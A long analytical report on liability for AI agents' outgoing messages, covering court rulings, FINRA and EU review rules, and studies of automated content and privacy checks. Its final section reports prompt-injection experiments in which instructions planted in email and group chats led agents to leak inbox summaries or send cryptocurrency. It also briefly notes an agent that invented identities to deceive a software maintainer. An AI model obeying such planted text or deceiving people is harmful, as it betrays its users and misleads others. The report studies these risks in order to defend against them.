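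The judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has put online, addresses most of the defenses a company might raise. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously. The court replied that the company had set the chatbot's limits, and it treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial conduct. Aesthetify also pointed out that a contractor had built the chatbot and that the training material contained no false titles, but the court held that the company answers for its contractor. The judges also addressed the argument that consumers know AI makes mistakes, saying that many trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people.

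After the association's warning letter, Aesthetify quickly switched the chatbot off, added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and installed a filter that suppressed the word in replies. The court took these changes as proof that the company had controlled the chatbot all along. It added that, even if liability depended on whether the company had taken care, the company should have foreseen such an obvious question before launch.

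A misleading statement breaks German unfair-competition law if it could lead a consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made, even if nobody lost money. Under a similar rule, an association could probably sue the bicycle company for telling customers about refunds it will not pay. The suit would not get the customer $900, but the company would face an order not to repeat the statement. In Hamm, the threatened fine was up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, a serious risk for a company whose agent writes thousands of messages.

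The Hamm ruling may be overturned, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The court also left open whether a company is responsible for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions. That would matter in a case where a user spent an hour getting an agent to offer a discount.

Two other German rulings concern statements about third parties. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) records a Hamburg case in which Grok, the chatbot on X, falsely claimed that a German association received government money. In LG München I (2026), decided on May 28, Munich's regional court granted two publishers an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which had linked the publishers to fraud and to unrelated companies. None of the linked pages contained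 these claims, so the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. It also found that Google could have checked them, at least by comparing each summary with its source pages.

This comparison is the same kind of evidence check that Cyber Sierra runs on its questionnaire answers. If the bicycle agent had blamed the refund on a named supplier's fraud, the supplier could have used this route, and the company would have had trouble arguing that no check was possible. According to Oxford Law Blogs, German courts in different branches of law are converging on holding the operator responsible, although most of these are lower-court decisions.

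American regulators have said similar things, but no ruling backs them yet. Katie Hass, who directs Utah's Division of Consumer Protection, told KSL that "the chatbot did it" would not excuse deceptive practices in the state. Hass was commenting on Brown's air conditioner, which the division did not investigate. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, said in September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, interprets the FTC's position as extending consumer-protection liability to what autonomous agents do.

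*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) stresses that no rule, statute or court holding supports Ferguson's remarks. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that Ferguson had also told lawmakers in April that the FTC should not become an overarching AI regulator. Ferguson overstated the facts when he said that, when AI companies had described a system as out of control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. The UK AI Security Institute's agent invented identities to deceive a software maintainer without being told to. The case for holding the company responsible does not depend on Ferguson's claim, since the company chose to give the agent a way to send messages.

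### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies when a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The statute's definition of AI covers systems with varying levels of autonomy that infer from their input how to generate outputs (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*), so it includes the bicycle agent.

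The ban is narrow, as the law firm Baker Botts points out. It removes a defense but does not create a claim, so the bicycle customer would still have to prove a contract, negligence or a deceptive practice. The company could still argue that the email did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that others, such as the vendor, were at fault. California already made people liable for harm caused by a lack of ordinary care, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*. A company can therefore still argue in a negligence case that it used reasonable care.

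AB 316 may matter most in settlement talks, where a company can no longer suggest that a court might blame the software. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no decided US case similar to Moffatt or Hamm as of June 2026. One likely reason is that the sums are small. Choice Home Warranty paid Brown, and Cursor refunded the customer who received its invented policy, so neither dispute produced a judgment.

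### What a human review changes

Review affects some of these claims much more than others.

| Claim | Does the company's care matter? | Effect of a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Generally no | Makes the promise authorized, if the approver had the power to grant it |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Yes | Helps the company if the approver examined the draft, and hurts it if they ignored an obvious error |
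| Order under German unfair-competition law | Not for the order itself, but for later fines | Little effect on the order; may help show that a later breach was not culpable |
| Order against a false statement about a third party, as in Munich | No | Little effect on the order; may show that the company knew what it was saying |

In a negligence case, a review record can provide the evidence of care that Air Canada did not offer. Sookman suggests that the airline might have defended itself by explaining how it had trained and tested the chatbot, since a statement can be wrong without being negligent. The Hangzhou provider won partly on this kind of evidence. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, advises AI providers to keep records ready for litigation, including incident logs and dated versions of their warnings.

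No ruling discussed here settles how much review counts as reasonable care. The Hamm court's remarks suggest that a company should at least prevent false answers to questions it can easily foresee, such as whether a shop's customer can still get a refund. A company that had tested that question, held every draft containing a refund and sampled its sent mail would have a respectable defense to a negligence claim if one bad email still went out. The defense would be weaker if its only evidence were a log showing that each approval came four seconds after the request. If the company had planted errors to test its reviewers, good results would support its defense, but the results would help the customer if reviewers missed most of the errors and management changed nothing.

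An approval can also make a message more clearly the company's own. If a manager with the power to grant late refunds approves the bicycle email, the company has decided to make the promise and can no longer say that nobody authorized it. This holds even if the manager did not read the draft, because contract law generally goes by what the recipient could reasonably understand, not what the sender privately meant. Approval by a clerk without that power would not supply actual authority, but apparent authority would not change, because the customer cannot see who approved the email. The problem is worse if the approver knows that a statement is false, because a customer who relied on it could then allege fraud.

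The rulings give little support to the idea that a company is safer if it doesn't review its agent's messages. In Hamm the court assumed that nobody had been involved in the individual answers and still attributed them to the company, and under UETA a contract can form without any review. The only argument a company keeps by not reviewing is that nobody approved the message, which carries little weight once a court treats the agent as the company's tool. The company also loses the chance to stop the message and the evidence that it tried. It may also break separate rules, because some sectors require review and false statements to authorities can be offences in themselves.

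### Disclaimers, vendors and insurance

Courts have differed on whether a general warning that AI can make mistakes protects a company. Such a warning helped the provider in Hangzhou. In Hamm, the court rejected the argument that consumers already know about such mistakes, and the Munich court held that the chance to check a statement does not excuse the company that made it. But the Munich court also noted that Google's summaries gave no hint that they might be unreliable, so a prominent warning might have helped Google. Air Canada does not appear to have relied on a disclaimer, so the question also remains open in British Columbia. Hinojosa argues that standard disclaimers should have no effect, because they undermine the reliance that companies invite when they present a chatbot as their official service channel.

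A specific limit should work better than a general warning. Apparent authority depends on what the company leads customers to believe, so the bicycle company could state in every email that a refund is valid only with a reference number from its payment system. A customer who received a promise without a number would then have a reason to question it. The company could also block any refund promise that lacks a number, so that it depends less on customers reading the notice.

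A vendor contract may let the company recover some of what it pays a customer, but it does not change what the company owes that customer. In *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks*, Pinsent Masons expects recovery to be possible in some circumstances when a third party supplied the tool. The amount may be small. Goryachev (2026), in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?*, cites an insurance-industry report that found standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. If the bicycle company pays its vendor $2,000 a month, the cap is $24,000. If the agent makes the same mistaken promise to 300 customers and the company has to pay each of them $900, it owes $270,000 and can recover less than a tenth of that.

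Insurance may cover part of the remaining cost. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* reports that in May 2025 Lloyd's of London introduced policies, through a startup called Armilla, for businesses sued by customers or third parties over an underperforming AI product. Lawsuit coverage would not necessarily reimburse a company that simply pays what its chatbot promised, as Choice Home Warranty did.

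## Rules that already require messages to be reviewed

The court rulings don't settle how much review counts as reasonable care, but some regulators have been more specific about who must read a message and when. US brokerage firms were reviewing their letters and advertisements long before AI agents existed, so the rules for them give some idea of how much review a business can sustain. Other rules hold a sender responsible for what it tells an authority, or require a person to make the decision that a message conveys.

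### How brokerage firms sort their messages

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organization that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* sorts a firm's written messages by audience:

- Correspondence goes to 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30-day period.
- A retail communication goes to more than 25 retail investors within such a period.
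- An institutional communication goes only to institutional investors, such as other brokerage firms, government bodies and larger retirement plans.

Anyone who is not an institutional investor counts as a retail investor, with or without an account at the firm.

A registered principal, meaning a supervisor with a FINRA registration, must approve a retail communication before the firm uses it. The principal's registration has to fit the subject. For example, FINRA says in its FAQ on the rule that a principal registered only for investment-company products and variable contracts may not approve an advertisement for a business development company, a type of fund that lends to businesses. This requirement is sensible because reviewers can catch a false statement, such as Cursor's invented one-device policy, only if they know the subject.

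Correspondence and institutional communications don't need a principal's approval before use. Some retail communications are also exempt, including posts in an interactive online forum and messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products. A notice to 2,000 customers that the office will close on Monday can therefore go out without approval.

Suppose a brokerage firm's AI agent writes, "The Harbor Bond Fund will pay you 6% a year, and you cannot lose money." The fund is invented. The table shows who would have to review that sentence before it went out.

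| Recipient | Category | Review before sending |
|---|---|---|
| One customer who asked about savings | Correspondence | Only if the firm's own procedures require it |
| 200 customers in one mailing | Retail communication | A principal must approve |
| Visitors to the firm's public website | Retail communication | A principal must approve |
| Members of an interactive online forum | Retail communication, exempt from prior approval | Only if the firm's own procedures require it |
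| Another brokerage firm | Institutional communication | Only if the firm's own procedures require it |
| The firm's own staff | Internal communication | Only if the firm's own procedures require it |

The sentence would break Rule 2210 in every row except the last, because the rule bans false, exaggerated and promissory claims in all communications with investors. The category determines only whether a principal has to see the sentence before an investor does. Most emails from a customer-service agent would probably fall into the first row, which doesn't require a principal to see them first.

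An agent's messages can also move from the first row to the second without anybody noticing. If ten customers a day ask about savings and the agent sends each the same sentence, it reaches the 26th customer on the third day and becomes a retail communication that no principal has approved. A program could count the recipients of identical text and hold the 26th copy. But a language model tends to word each reply differently, and the rule's definitions do not specify when two differently worded emails count as one communication.

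Firms must also file retail communications that promote a specific mutual fund with FINRA's advertising department within 10 business days of first use. During its first year, a new firm must file anything it plans to publish on a website or in other public media at least 10 business days beforehand.

### What counts as a review

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* lets each firm decide, according to risk, how much of its correspondence and internal messages to review. The rule sets no minimum share, but the firm's procedures must at least identify messages on certain subjects, such as customer complaints and instructions about money or securities. A firm that doesn't review all correspondence before use must train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and check that they comply.

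That trade works less well for agents. A supervisor who reads a small sample of an experienced broker's emails relies on the broker's training and judgment for the rest. An agent cannot take a training course in the same sense. The nearest equivalent is to test it on the kinds of questions customers ask, but a good result gives less assurance about how it will handle an email unlike any in the test.

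A registered principal must carry out the reviews, and a written record must show who reviewed which message, when, and what the firm did about any significant problem. The principal may delegate some of the work to unregistered staff but remains responsible for it. Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review," but the rule doesn't specify how carefully the reviewer has to read. A record with only a name and a date doesn't show how long the reviewer spent on the message.

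Rule 3110 also requires a firm's procedures to prohibit supervisors from supervising their own activities, reporting to the people they supervise, or having those people set their pay. It makes an exception for cases such as one-person firms. On many approval screens for AI agents, the person who asked for the email also approves it. A broker's approval of an email from the broker's own agent would be a useful check, but it probably would not count as supervision.

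Firms must keep these messages for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place, according to Open Exam Prep, a study site for the industry's licensing exams. For a retail communication, the firm must record which principal approved it and when. If no principal approved it beforehand, the firm must record who prepared or distributed it. For correspondence, the firm must be able to find out who prepared it and who reviewed it. These requirements assume that a person prepared the message. When an agent writes an email without a request from an employee, the firm has to decide whose name to record, preferably before the agent starts sending messages.

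### FINRA's guidance on AI agents

FINRA has not written separate rules for AI. In 2024 it confirmed that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or AI generates them. It added that a chatbot's messages may fall into any of the three categories, depending on their nature and how many people receive them.

FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance from its December 2025 oversight report, suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, track which version of a model they used and when, and have people check outputs regularly for errors. It warns that agents may act beyond the authority their user intended, and that long chains of steps make their results hard to trace. It tells firms to consider where a person should review an agent's work but does not specify where.

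*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, described the agents that firms had begun to explore, including conversational agents that answer people and carry out tasks across several systems. The post created no new requirements, but Ruppert noted that agents lack human employees' tacit knowledge and may be less predictable than ordinary supervision assumes.

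FINRA published its next oversight report on December 7, 2026. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, a quarter of member firms had told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA suggested safeguards for agents, including narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payments or account changes. These would stop an agent from moving a customer's savings into the Harbor Bond Fund, but not from telling the customer that the fund cannot lose money, since an agent that answers customers needs access to email.

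### Statements to authorities

Rules on messages to authorities focus less on who reads the draft than on who is to blame if the message is false. They differ mainly in what the sender must have known to be at fault.

Suppose an AI agent at a company that sells electricity emails the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, to say that a power plant was available all week. The plant was actually under repair for two days, and nobody at the company read the email before it went out.

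The general US law on false statements, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to lie to the federal government. The statement must be false in a way that matters, and the person must have acted "knowingly and willfully." The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. In the power-plant example, a prosecutor would struggle to name anybody who knew the email was false, because nobody had read it. The law also covers only federal matters, so a false tip to city police, like the one in Philadelphia, would normally fall under state or local law.

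The state-of-mind requirement seems to reward companies for not reading what their agents send. But US courts allow a jury to treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge. A manager who suspected that the agent's reports were wrong and chose not to look could therefore be held liable, though one who never thought about it probably would not be, at least under this statute.

Under a Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rule, 18 CFR 35.41(b), a company allowed to sell wholesale electricity at market rates must give accurate information, and must not leave out anything important, in any communication with FERC, grid operators or market monitors. FERC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone, but the company has a defense if it exercised due diligence to prevent such errors. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

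In the example, the email breaks this rule unless the company had exercised due diligence to prevent the mistake. The regulation doesn't list the steps that count as due diligence. An automated check of each statement about a plant against the maintenance log would be good evidence of it, and so would review by someone with access to that log. Approval by a reviewer who saw only the email would be weak evidence, because that person could not have known that the plant was under repair. The FERC rule therefore gives companies a reason to review messages well, whereas under section 1001 alone they might be better off not knowing that a statement is false.

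The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) goes further and requires a particular person to vouch for each filing. Its April 2024 guidance on AI tools applies existing rules to documents that AI helped to write. A person must sign the document and insert the signature personally, so an AI system cannot sign. Anyone who signs or files a document with the office certifies that they believe its statements to be true and that its factual claims have support, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances. Under the guidance, simply relying on the accuracy of an AI tool is not a reasonable inquiry. Filers have no general duty to tell the office that AI helped with a document.

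The certification follows Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which applies to lawyers in US federal courts. The USPTO can sanction a violation by striking the document, giving it less weight, ending the proceeding, or referring a patent lawyer for discipline. The office also limits its filing accounts to natural persons, so an agent cannot have its own account, but a person could still lend one to an agent.

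There are good reasons to require a named person to sign a patent filing. A patent examiner cannot repeat every experiment an applicant describes, so the office has to trust much of what it receives. Unlike an AI agent, a lawyer has a license to lose and fears fines, and so has a motive to check the filing. A signature also settles in advance who is responsible for checking, so the engineer, the manager and the lawyer don't each assume that somebody else has read the draft.

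But a signature is useful only to the extent that the signer has checked the filing. A lawyer who signs 40 AI-drafted filings in an afternoon accepts responsibility for all of them but may not have read any. This breaches the USPTO's rule, but the office will usually discover the breach only after a statement in one of the filings turns out to be false.

### Messages that tell workers of a decision

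An internal message can deliver a decision as well as information. For example, a delivery company's agent might email a courier, "We have suspended your account because you canceled four deliveries last week." Every statement in the email may be true, but EU law focuses more on who decided to suspend the account.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing access to work would almost certainly qualify, but a reminder to change a password would not. The law allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by another law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene and contest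 the decision.

Because of the word "solely", whether Article 22 applies depends on the quality of the human review. If a manager really considers the courier's case and then suspends the account, Article 22 does not apply, even if software recommended the suspension. The EU's data-protection authorities wrote in 2018 guidelines that a token review is not enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply to an employer whose manager simply follows a risk score.

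The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) is stricter, but it covers only people who work through digital labor platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give its reasons in writing by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law.

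On such a platform, a reviewer working through a queue of outgoing emails could correct the tone of the courier's email and approve it without reviewing the software's decision to suspend him. To decide on the suspension, the reviewer would need the delivery records and perhaps the courier's side of the story, since he may have canceled because the app sent him to a restaurant that had closed.

The directive also protects the people who oversee a platform's automated systems. They must have authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. FINRA's ban on reviewers who report to the people they supervise addresses a similar worry. A reviewer may spot a bad message and approve it anyway because rejecting it would hurt their career, and more training would not prevent that.

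### Telling recipients about the AI, and the EU's rule on oversight

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The notice must come no later than the first interaction, and the provider can omit it only if this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act would give existing systems more time to meet a separate duty, to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect, but would not delay the duty to inform people.

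Cursor's support agent, which signed its emails "Sam", would probably break this rule if it wrote to European customers today. It is less clear whether the rule applies when an agent drafts an email and an employee edits it and sends it under their own name. The recipient is arguably dealing with the employee, so an approval step might remove the need for a notice. The duty falls on the provider, which is usually the company that developed the system, but a business that builds an agent and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider.

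The rule for published text is more explicit about human review. Under Article 50, an organization that uses AI to write text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A city council's AI-written notice about water quality would need a label if it went straight to the website, but not if an editor had reviewed it and taken responsibility for it. Article 50 does not specify how thorough the review must be, so a quick glance could satisfy the wording, and readers would lose the label without gaining much protection.

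Article 14 of the same law explicitly mentions automation bias. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of this bias and can disregard or reverse the system's output. Awareness is a modest goal, since a reviewer can know about the bias and still be influenced by it.

Most business correspondence falls outside Article 14, because the law reserves the high-risk category for listed uses such as recruitment, managing workers, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The list does not include answering questions about refunds. It probably does cover an agent that ranks job applicants and emails the rejections, but only because of the ranking. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Commission's November 2025 proposal would postpone them for these uses, to December 2027 at the latest.

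For one listed use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, Article 14 requires more than awareness. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anybody acts on it. Lawmakers evidently thought one reviewer was not enough when a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest. Article 14 has no similar rule for letters or emails.

### How many approved messages still break the rules

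Rulemakers thought these reviews were necessary, but that is not evidence that the reviews catch errors. FINRA has published figures that are relevant to this question because its staff check many communications after a firm's own principal has approved them.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) covers retail communications that 593 firms had to file from 2023 to 2025. Firms filed 172,898 of them after first use, and FINRA's staff found that 10% did not comply with its rules. Firms filed another 4,501 before first use, and 24% of those did not comply. A qualified principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, so principals had approved more than 18,000 communications that FINRA's staff later found noncompliant.

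The noncompliance rate is higher for communications filed before use mostly because of new firms, not because early filing leads to worse work. New firms submitted 1,295 of the 4,501 filings in that group, and 69% of theirs did not comply. Those made up roughly four fifths of the group's noncompliant filings. Approval by a principal seems to be a weak safeguard at a firm that has not yet learned the rules. A company that has just introduced an AI agent may be in a similar position, with reviewers who do not yet know what the agent tends to get wrong.

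A fault in these figures can be a misleading claim about returns or a purely technical violation, and FINRA doesn't report how many there are of each. The filings are mostly promotional material about particular products, so they are a poor guide to faults in everyday email. Some of the faults may reflect honest disagreement between a principal and FINRA's staff about what counts as balanced.

The largest gap in the data is the number of drafts that principals rejected. Suppose principals received 1,000 drafts, of which 100 were bad, and approved them all. The failure rate after approval would be 10%. Suppose instead that 400 of the 1,000 were bad and the principals caught 333 of them. Of the 667 drafts they released, 67 would be bad, so the failure rate would again be 10%. The published figure is therefore the same whether principals caught none of the bad drafts or 83% of them. To tell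 which, a firm would have to record what its reviewers reject, or plant errors and count how many the reviewers find.

The median firm filed eight communications in three years, and all 593 firms together filed about 177,000. A company whose agents send 2,000 messages a day would send that many in 89 days. Firms also produce material that they don't have to file, so principals approve more than these numbers suggest. Even so, the experience of brokerage firms shows that prior approval is workable for advertisements, but gives little reason to think it would work for everything an agent writes.

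FINRA has proposed to drop the universal requirement and let each firm decide which kinds of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. It took comments on the proposal until September 11, 2026. Firms would have to consider factors such as the complexity of the product, the experience of whoever prepared the message, and whether the message recommends an investment. Research reports for retail investors would still need prior review. FINRA's reasons for the change include the speed and volume of AI-generated messages and the difficulty of applying the old categories to social media.

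The proposal would also allow AI to review messages. FINRA accepts that generative AI can be part of a firm's system for supervising communications, provided the firm vets, tests and monitors it. Some commenters had told FINRA that mandatory human approval is incompatible with extensive use of AI to review messages. That is true, but it is an argument about convenience, and it would be stronger with evidence that automated reviewers miss no more problems than principals do.

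FINRA acknowledges that its proposal may reduce oversight of some communications, but it expects no material loss of investor protection, partly because firms would remain fully responsible for what they send. However, holding firms responsible after the fact is slow. In 2025, FINRA's staff took an average of 15 business days to review a communication filed after first use, down from 38 in 2023. An agent that sends 2,000 messages a day would send another 30,000 in that time.

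## Tests of automated checks on content and tone

FINRA's proposal would let software do some of the reviewing that supervisors do now, so it matters how many bad messages the software catches. Content checks compare a draft with information the organization already has, such as a customer's order record, while anomaly detection compares it with the agent's past messages.

The two methods can disagree about the same draft. A content check that looks up the order will hold the email that promised a late refund on a $900 bicycle, because the 30-day return period has ended. Anomaly detection will probably pass it, because the agent routinely writes to customers about refunds. If the agent answers a customer in Portuguese for the first time, correctly and politely, anomaly detection may hold the reply, while a content check should pass it.

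### What a content check compares a draft with

The table applies four common content checks to the bicycle email.

| Compared with | Question about the bicycle email | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | Does the order record support a refund? | Errors in the record, and facts that nobody recorded |
| Confidential-data rules | Does the email contain a card number or another customer's details? | Sensitive facts in ordinary words |
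| Recipient list | Does the address match the one on the order? | A false statement to the right person |
| Forbidden commitments | Does the email promise money? | A promise in unexpected wording |

A program can compare two addresses exactly, but it can't recognize every promise. A rule that searches for "refund" and "approved" will miss "you'll see the $900 back in your account by Friday." A language model can usually recognize that sentence as a promise, but it will sometimes be wrong, and finding out how often requires a test.

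Confidential data raises a similar problem. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company that scans text before sending it to an outside AI provider, and notes that the same number can be harmless in one sentence and sensitive in another. Depending on the use, the company's system blocks the text, masks the sensitive parts, or replaces them with realistic substitutes and restores the originals in the provider's response. Substitution would not suit outbound email, because the customer would receive the substitutes.

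### A check on AI-drafted replies to patients

The most informative test of a content check used real correspondence from Stanford Health Care, where a language model drafts replies to patients' messages and clinicians decide whether to use the drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) collected 146,681 exchanges from a three-month period, each containing the patient's message, the AI's draft and the reply the clinician sent.

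To list what can go wrong, physicians and researchers first wrote 37 error codes. A language model then applied them to 1,000 exchanges and proposed 13 more for errors that didn't fit any of them. A physician merged duplicates and split codes that were too broad. The final list had 59 codes in five domains: clinical reasoning, communication quality, privacy and security, bias and stigmatization, and accessibility.

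The check is a language model that first determines whether a draft contains an error and, if so, assigns the matching codes. In the basic version, the model receives the patient's message, the draft and some data from the patient's record. In the enhanced version, it also receives up to five similar messages from the archive, with clinicians' replies.

To find those examples, software converts each message into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. It then ranks archived messages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. It searches only messages with the same physician, department and specialty. A physician reviewed 56 of these searches and found the results helpful in about 86%.

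A physician also labeled the errors in 100 drafts, and the researchers compared the two versions of the check with those labels.

| Result on 100 drafts | Basic check | Check with past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts given exactly the physician's codes | 33 | 50 |
| Physician's errors that the check found | 29% | 58% |
| Flags that matched a physician's error | 23% | 44% |

Past replies clearly helped, but even the enhanced check missed 43 of the 102 errors the physician identified, and 75 of its 134 flags matched none of them. This standard is strict because a flag with the wrong code counts as wrong even if it points to a real problem. When the researchers compared only the five broad domains, the enhanced check found 64% of the errors, and about 60% of its flags were right.

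These percentages would not carry over to most business email. The researchers chose the 100 drafts so that about half had a flag, and the physician found errors in 57 of them. If only one draft in 200 had an error, a much smaller share of flags would be right. Also, only one physician labeled the drafts, and another might have labeled some differently.

The enhanced check flagged communication problems in 32 drafts, twice as many as the physician did, but it flagged clinical reasoning problems in only 36, compared with the physician's 54. It was particularly weak on drafts that broke the clinic's own procedures, some of which were unwritten.

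Chen and colleagues then ran the enhanced check on 1,570 drafts to compare those clinicians had used with those they had discarded. It found 36 errors in the 132 used drafts, or 0.27 per draft, and 989 errors in the 1,438 discarded drafts, or 0.69 per draft. Clinicians therefore seem to have avoided many of the worse drafts. Incomplete answers, another patient's data, wrong names and a lack of empathy were less common in the drafts they used.

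A few subtler errors were slightly more common in the used drafts: failing to say that a patient needed more urgent care, departing from clinical guidelines, leaving out advice on when to seek help, and omitting other possible diagnoses. Most of these are omissions, which are hard to notice because the reader has to think of what is missing. The researchers had expected this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak because the differences were between 0.3 and 1.1 percentage points. With only 132 used drafts, each difference could come from one or two messages.

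The clinician may also have corrected a used draft before sending it, so the patient did not necessarily receive it as written. But the check that counted the errors tends to miss errors of clinical reasoning, so the used drafts may well have contained more of these than it found.

### Private data in agents' messages

Agents can disclose private data even when nobody is trying to trick them. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents 936 office tasks in working copies of Gmail, Slack and nine other applications. In one task, a recruiter asked an agent to update a hiring manager about a candidate, and the agent included the candidate's background check.

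The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash running in Google's agent software. The software around the model also affected the rate, as Claude Opus 5 leaked data in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw. All 12 agents completed more than 93% of the tasks, so an agent can complete nearly all its tasks and still leak data in many of them.

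Leaks in ordinary office work are probably much rarer. The researchers worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, though without asking for private data, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something. The results are more useful for comparing kinds of data. On average, the agents leaked 84.7% of personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 29.4% of US Social Security numbers and 17.1% of credit-card details.

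The confidential-data rules that are easiest to write cover the data that agents already protect best. A program can recognize a card number by its fixed format, but a preference can take any form. *Capable but Careless* (2026) attributes leaks to agents including more than the task requires. To catch that, a check has to take into account what the message is for and who will read it.

Testing an agent once is not enough, because an agent that handles a candidate's file correctly in one run might disclose it in another. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times instead of once, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points, depending on the agent.

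Messages to colleagues need checking as well. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them now old, on 125 simulated workplace tasks. Depending on the model, agents disclosed something sensitive in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. They leaked more in messages to superiors than to subordinates, and generally less to outsiders than to people in the same company. Stability Solutions gives its internal agents as much information as possible, so it is relying on all of that information being suitable for its staff to see.

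When Fu and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information, the share of cases with a disclosure fell only from 27.8% to 21.3%. The share of necessary information that reached the recipient also fell, from 93% to 81%. A manager who receives an incomplete report may make a worse decision, even if the report reveals nothing sensitive.

Cai, Huang and Hou (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests*, used 149 email tasks to test a separate check at the point of sending, which does not depend on the agent's own restraint. When the agent tries to send an email, software captures the recipient, subject and text, and a second model passes or rejects the draft. The agent rewrites a rejected draft using the second model's comments. Only the exact text that passed can be sent, so each rewrite is checked for new mistakes.

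The researchers compared this arrangement with one in which a small local model first rewrote each draft to remove private details. They also tested the rewriting without a final check. The table shows how many of the 149 tasks ended in a leak with ordinary requests and with requests that pressed for exact figures or raw records.

| Arrangement | Leaks, ordinary requests | Leaks, pressing requests |
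|---|---|---|
| Check, with the agent repairing rejected drafts | 17 (11.4%) | 42 (28.2%) |
| Local rewriting only | 8 (5.4%) | 32 (21.5%) |
| Local rewriting, then the check | 6 (4.0%) | 28 (18.8%) |

Adding the check after rewriting prevented only two leaks with ordinary requests and four with pressing ones, assuming the runs are comparable. Rewriting every draft seems to have worked better than looking for bad ones and repairing them. Every arrangement used the check, rewriting, or both, so the test can't show how many leaks the check prevents by itself. A model from the same family as the checker counted the leaks, so if the two miss the same kinds of leaks, the true number is higher.

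Even the best arrangement leaked in nearly a fifth of tasks when the request was pushy, as requests from customers and journalists often are. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) argues for deciding who should receive which information before the agent acts, instead of filtering its output afterwards. This is sensible when the task is predictable. For example, an agent that answers delivery questions does not need access to medical notes.

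### Messages that an outsider provokes

Outsiders can also manipulate an agent, as De Ceukelaire found with customer-service bots. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) measured how often such attempts succeed. The researchers gave an agent real test accounts for email and chat, then planted malicious instructions in material it would read. The attacker wanted a summary of the user's inbox in some cases and a cryptocurrency payment in others. The attacks succeeded in 10.7% to 29.6% of the 169 cases, depending on which of five models the agent used.

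Instructions in incoming email succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases. Even a 2% success rate is worrying for an agent with a public address, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, an attacker who sent 50 emails would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

In group chats, every attack succeeded with every model, partly because the software around the model labeled messages from anyone in the group as if they came from the agent's user. A better model would not necessarily fix that, so a company that puts an agent in a chat with customers or suppliers should find out how its software labels their messages.

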